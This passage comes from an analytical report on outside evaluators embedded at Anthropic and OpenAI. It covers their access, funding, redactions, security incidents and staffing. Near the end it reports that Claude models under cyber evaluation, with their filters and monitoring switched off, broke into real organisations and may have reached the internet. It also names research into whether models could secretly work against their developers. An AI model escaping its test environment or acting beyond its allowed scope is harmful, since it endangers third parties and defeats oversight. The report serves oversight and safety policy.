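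Anthropic has gone further so far. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may object to these in public without revealing the redacted content.

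OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The agreements are for short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and as meeting its commitments under the White House accord.

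| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays it and has other business with it |
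| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
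| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysing what happens inside models, to monitor and correct training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

As thezvi points out, none of the four OpenAI projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the most important gap for compliance. METR's work at Anthropic does cover the company's practices. Neither company's published agreement terms describe simulated attacks on its staff, buildings or network. An embedded evaluator might suspect that a help desk resets passwords too easily, but someone would still have to call and request a reset to confirm it.

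#### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that both AI developers chose their own evaluators and can presumably choose others next year, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners. The Gujarat experiment replaced the kind of arrangement the developers have. The published terms also don't provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the evaluators' work.

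METR's funding is closer to the Gujarat model. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. It still depends on developers' goodwill for that access. Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

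Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. Within weeks of the pledge, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

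#### Secrecy

Two reports that METR published on 5 November show what an evaluator with deep access can contribute. Anthropic arranged this work before the pledge and treats it as separate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR will publicly disagree with a company that gives it access.

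Readers can't check much of the reasoning in the other report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would have given other developers a guide to going faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. A regulator with the power to read the full version could check that judgement without publishing the details.

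Giving secrets to outsiders also gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic, METR's embedded team is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This protects Anthropic but leaves fewer experts to catch the team's mistakes.

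#### Too few experts

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. His company may gain from more testing, but the team's limited time supports his objection. Six people working for four months put in about two person-years, while Anthropic produces new material every day, so they can investigate only a few questions well.

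The shortage of money is probably easier to fix than the shortage of qualified testers. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Training people takes longer, and METR already appears on both developers' lists. If regulators also required second teams and random assignment, they would need several times as many qualified testers as seem to be available now. Regulators might do better to start with planted weaknesses, which show how well the existing testers perform and take only a few people to set up.

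#### Live tests that escape

More realistic tests can also do more harm. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when Claude models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, they were running without the public versions' standard filters and monitoring. Involving an outside specialist, Irregular, did not prevent the accident. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations the day it found signs that the models might have reached the internet. It now plans tighter controls on outside testing environments and closer monitoring of network activity.

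Making the target realistic carries different risks from making the attacker realistic. Human testers can attack a developer's live network fairly safely if they agree on limits and someone can stop them. An AI attacker with its safeguards switched off may act faster than anyone can intervene, so it should work on a copy of the network with no route to the internet. Testers should try to break out of that copy themselves before starting the model.
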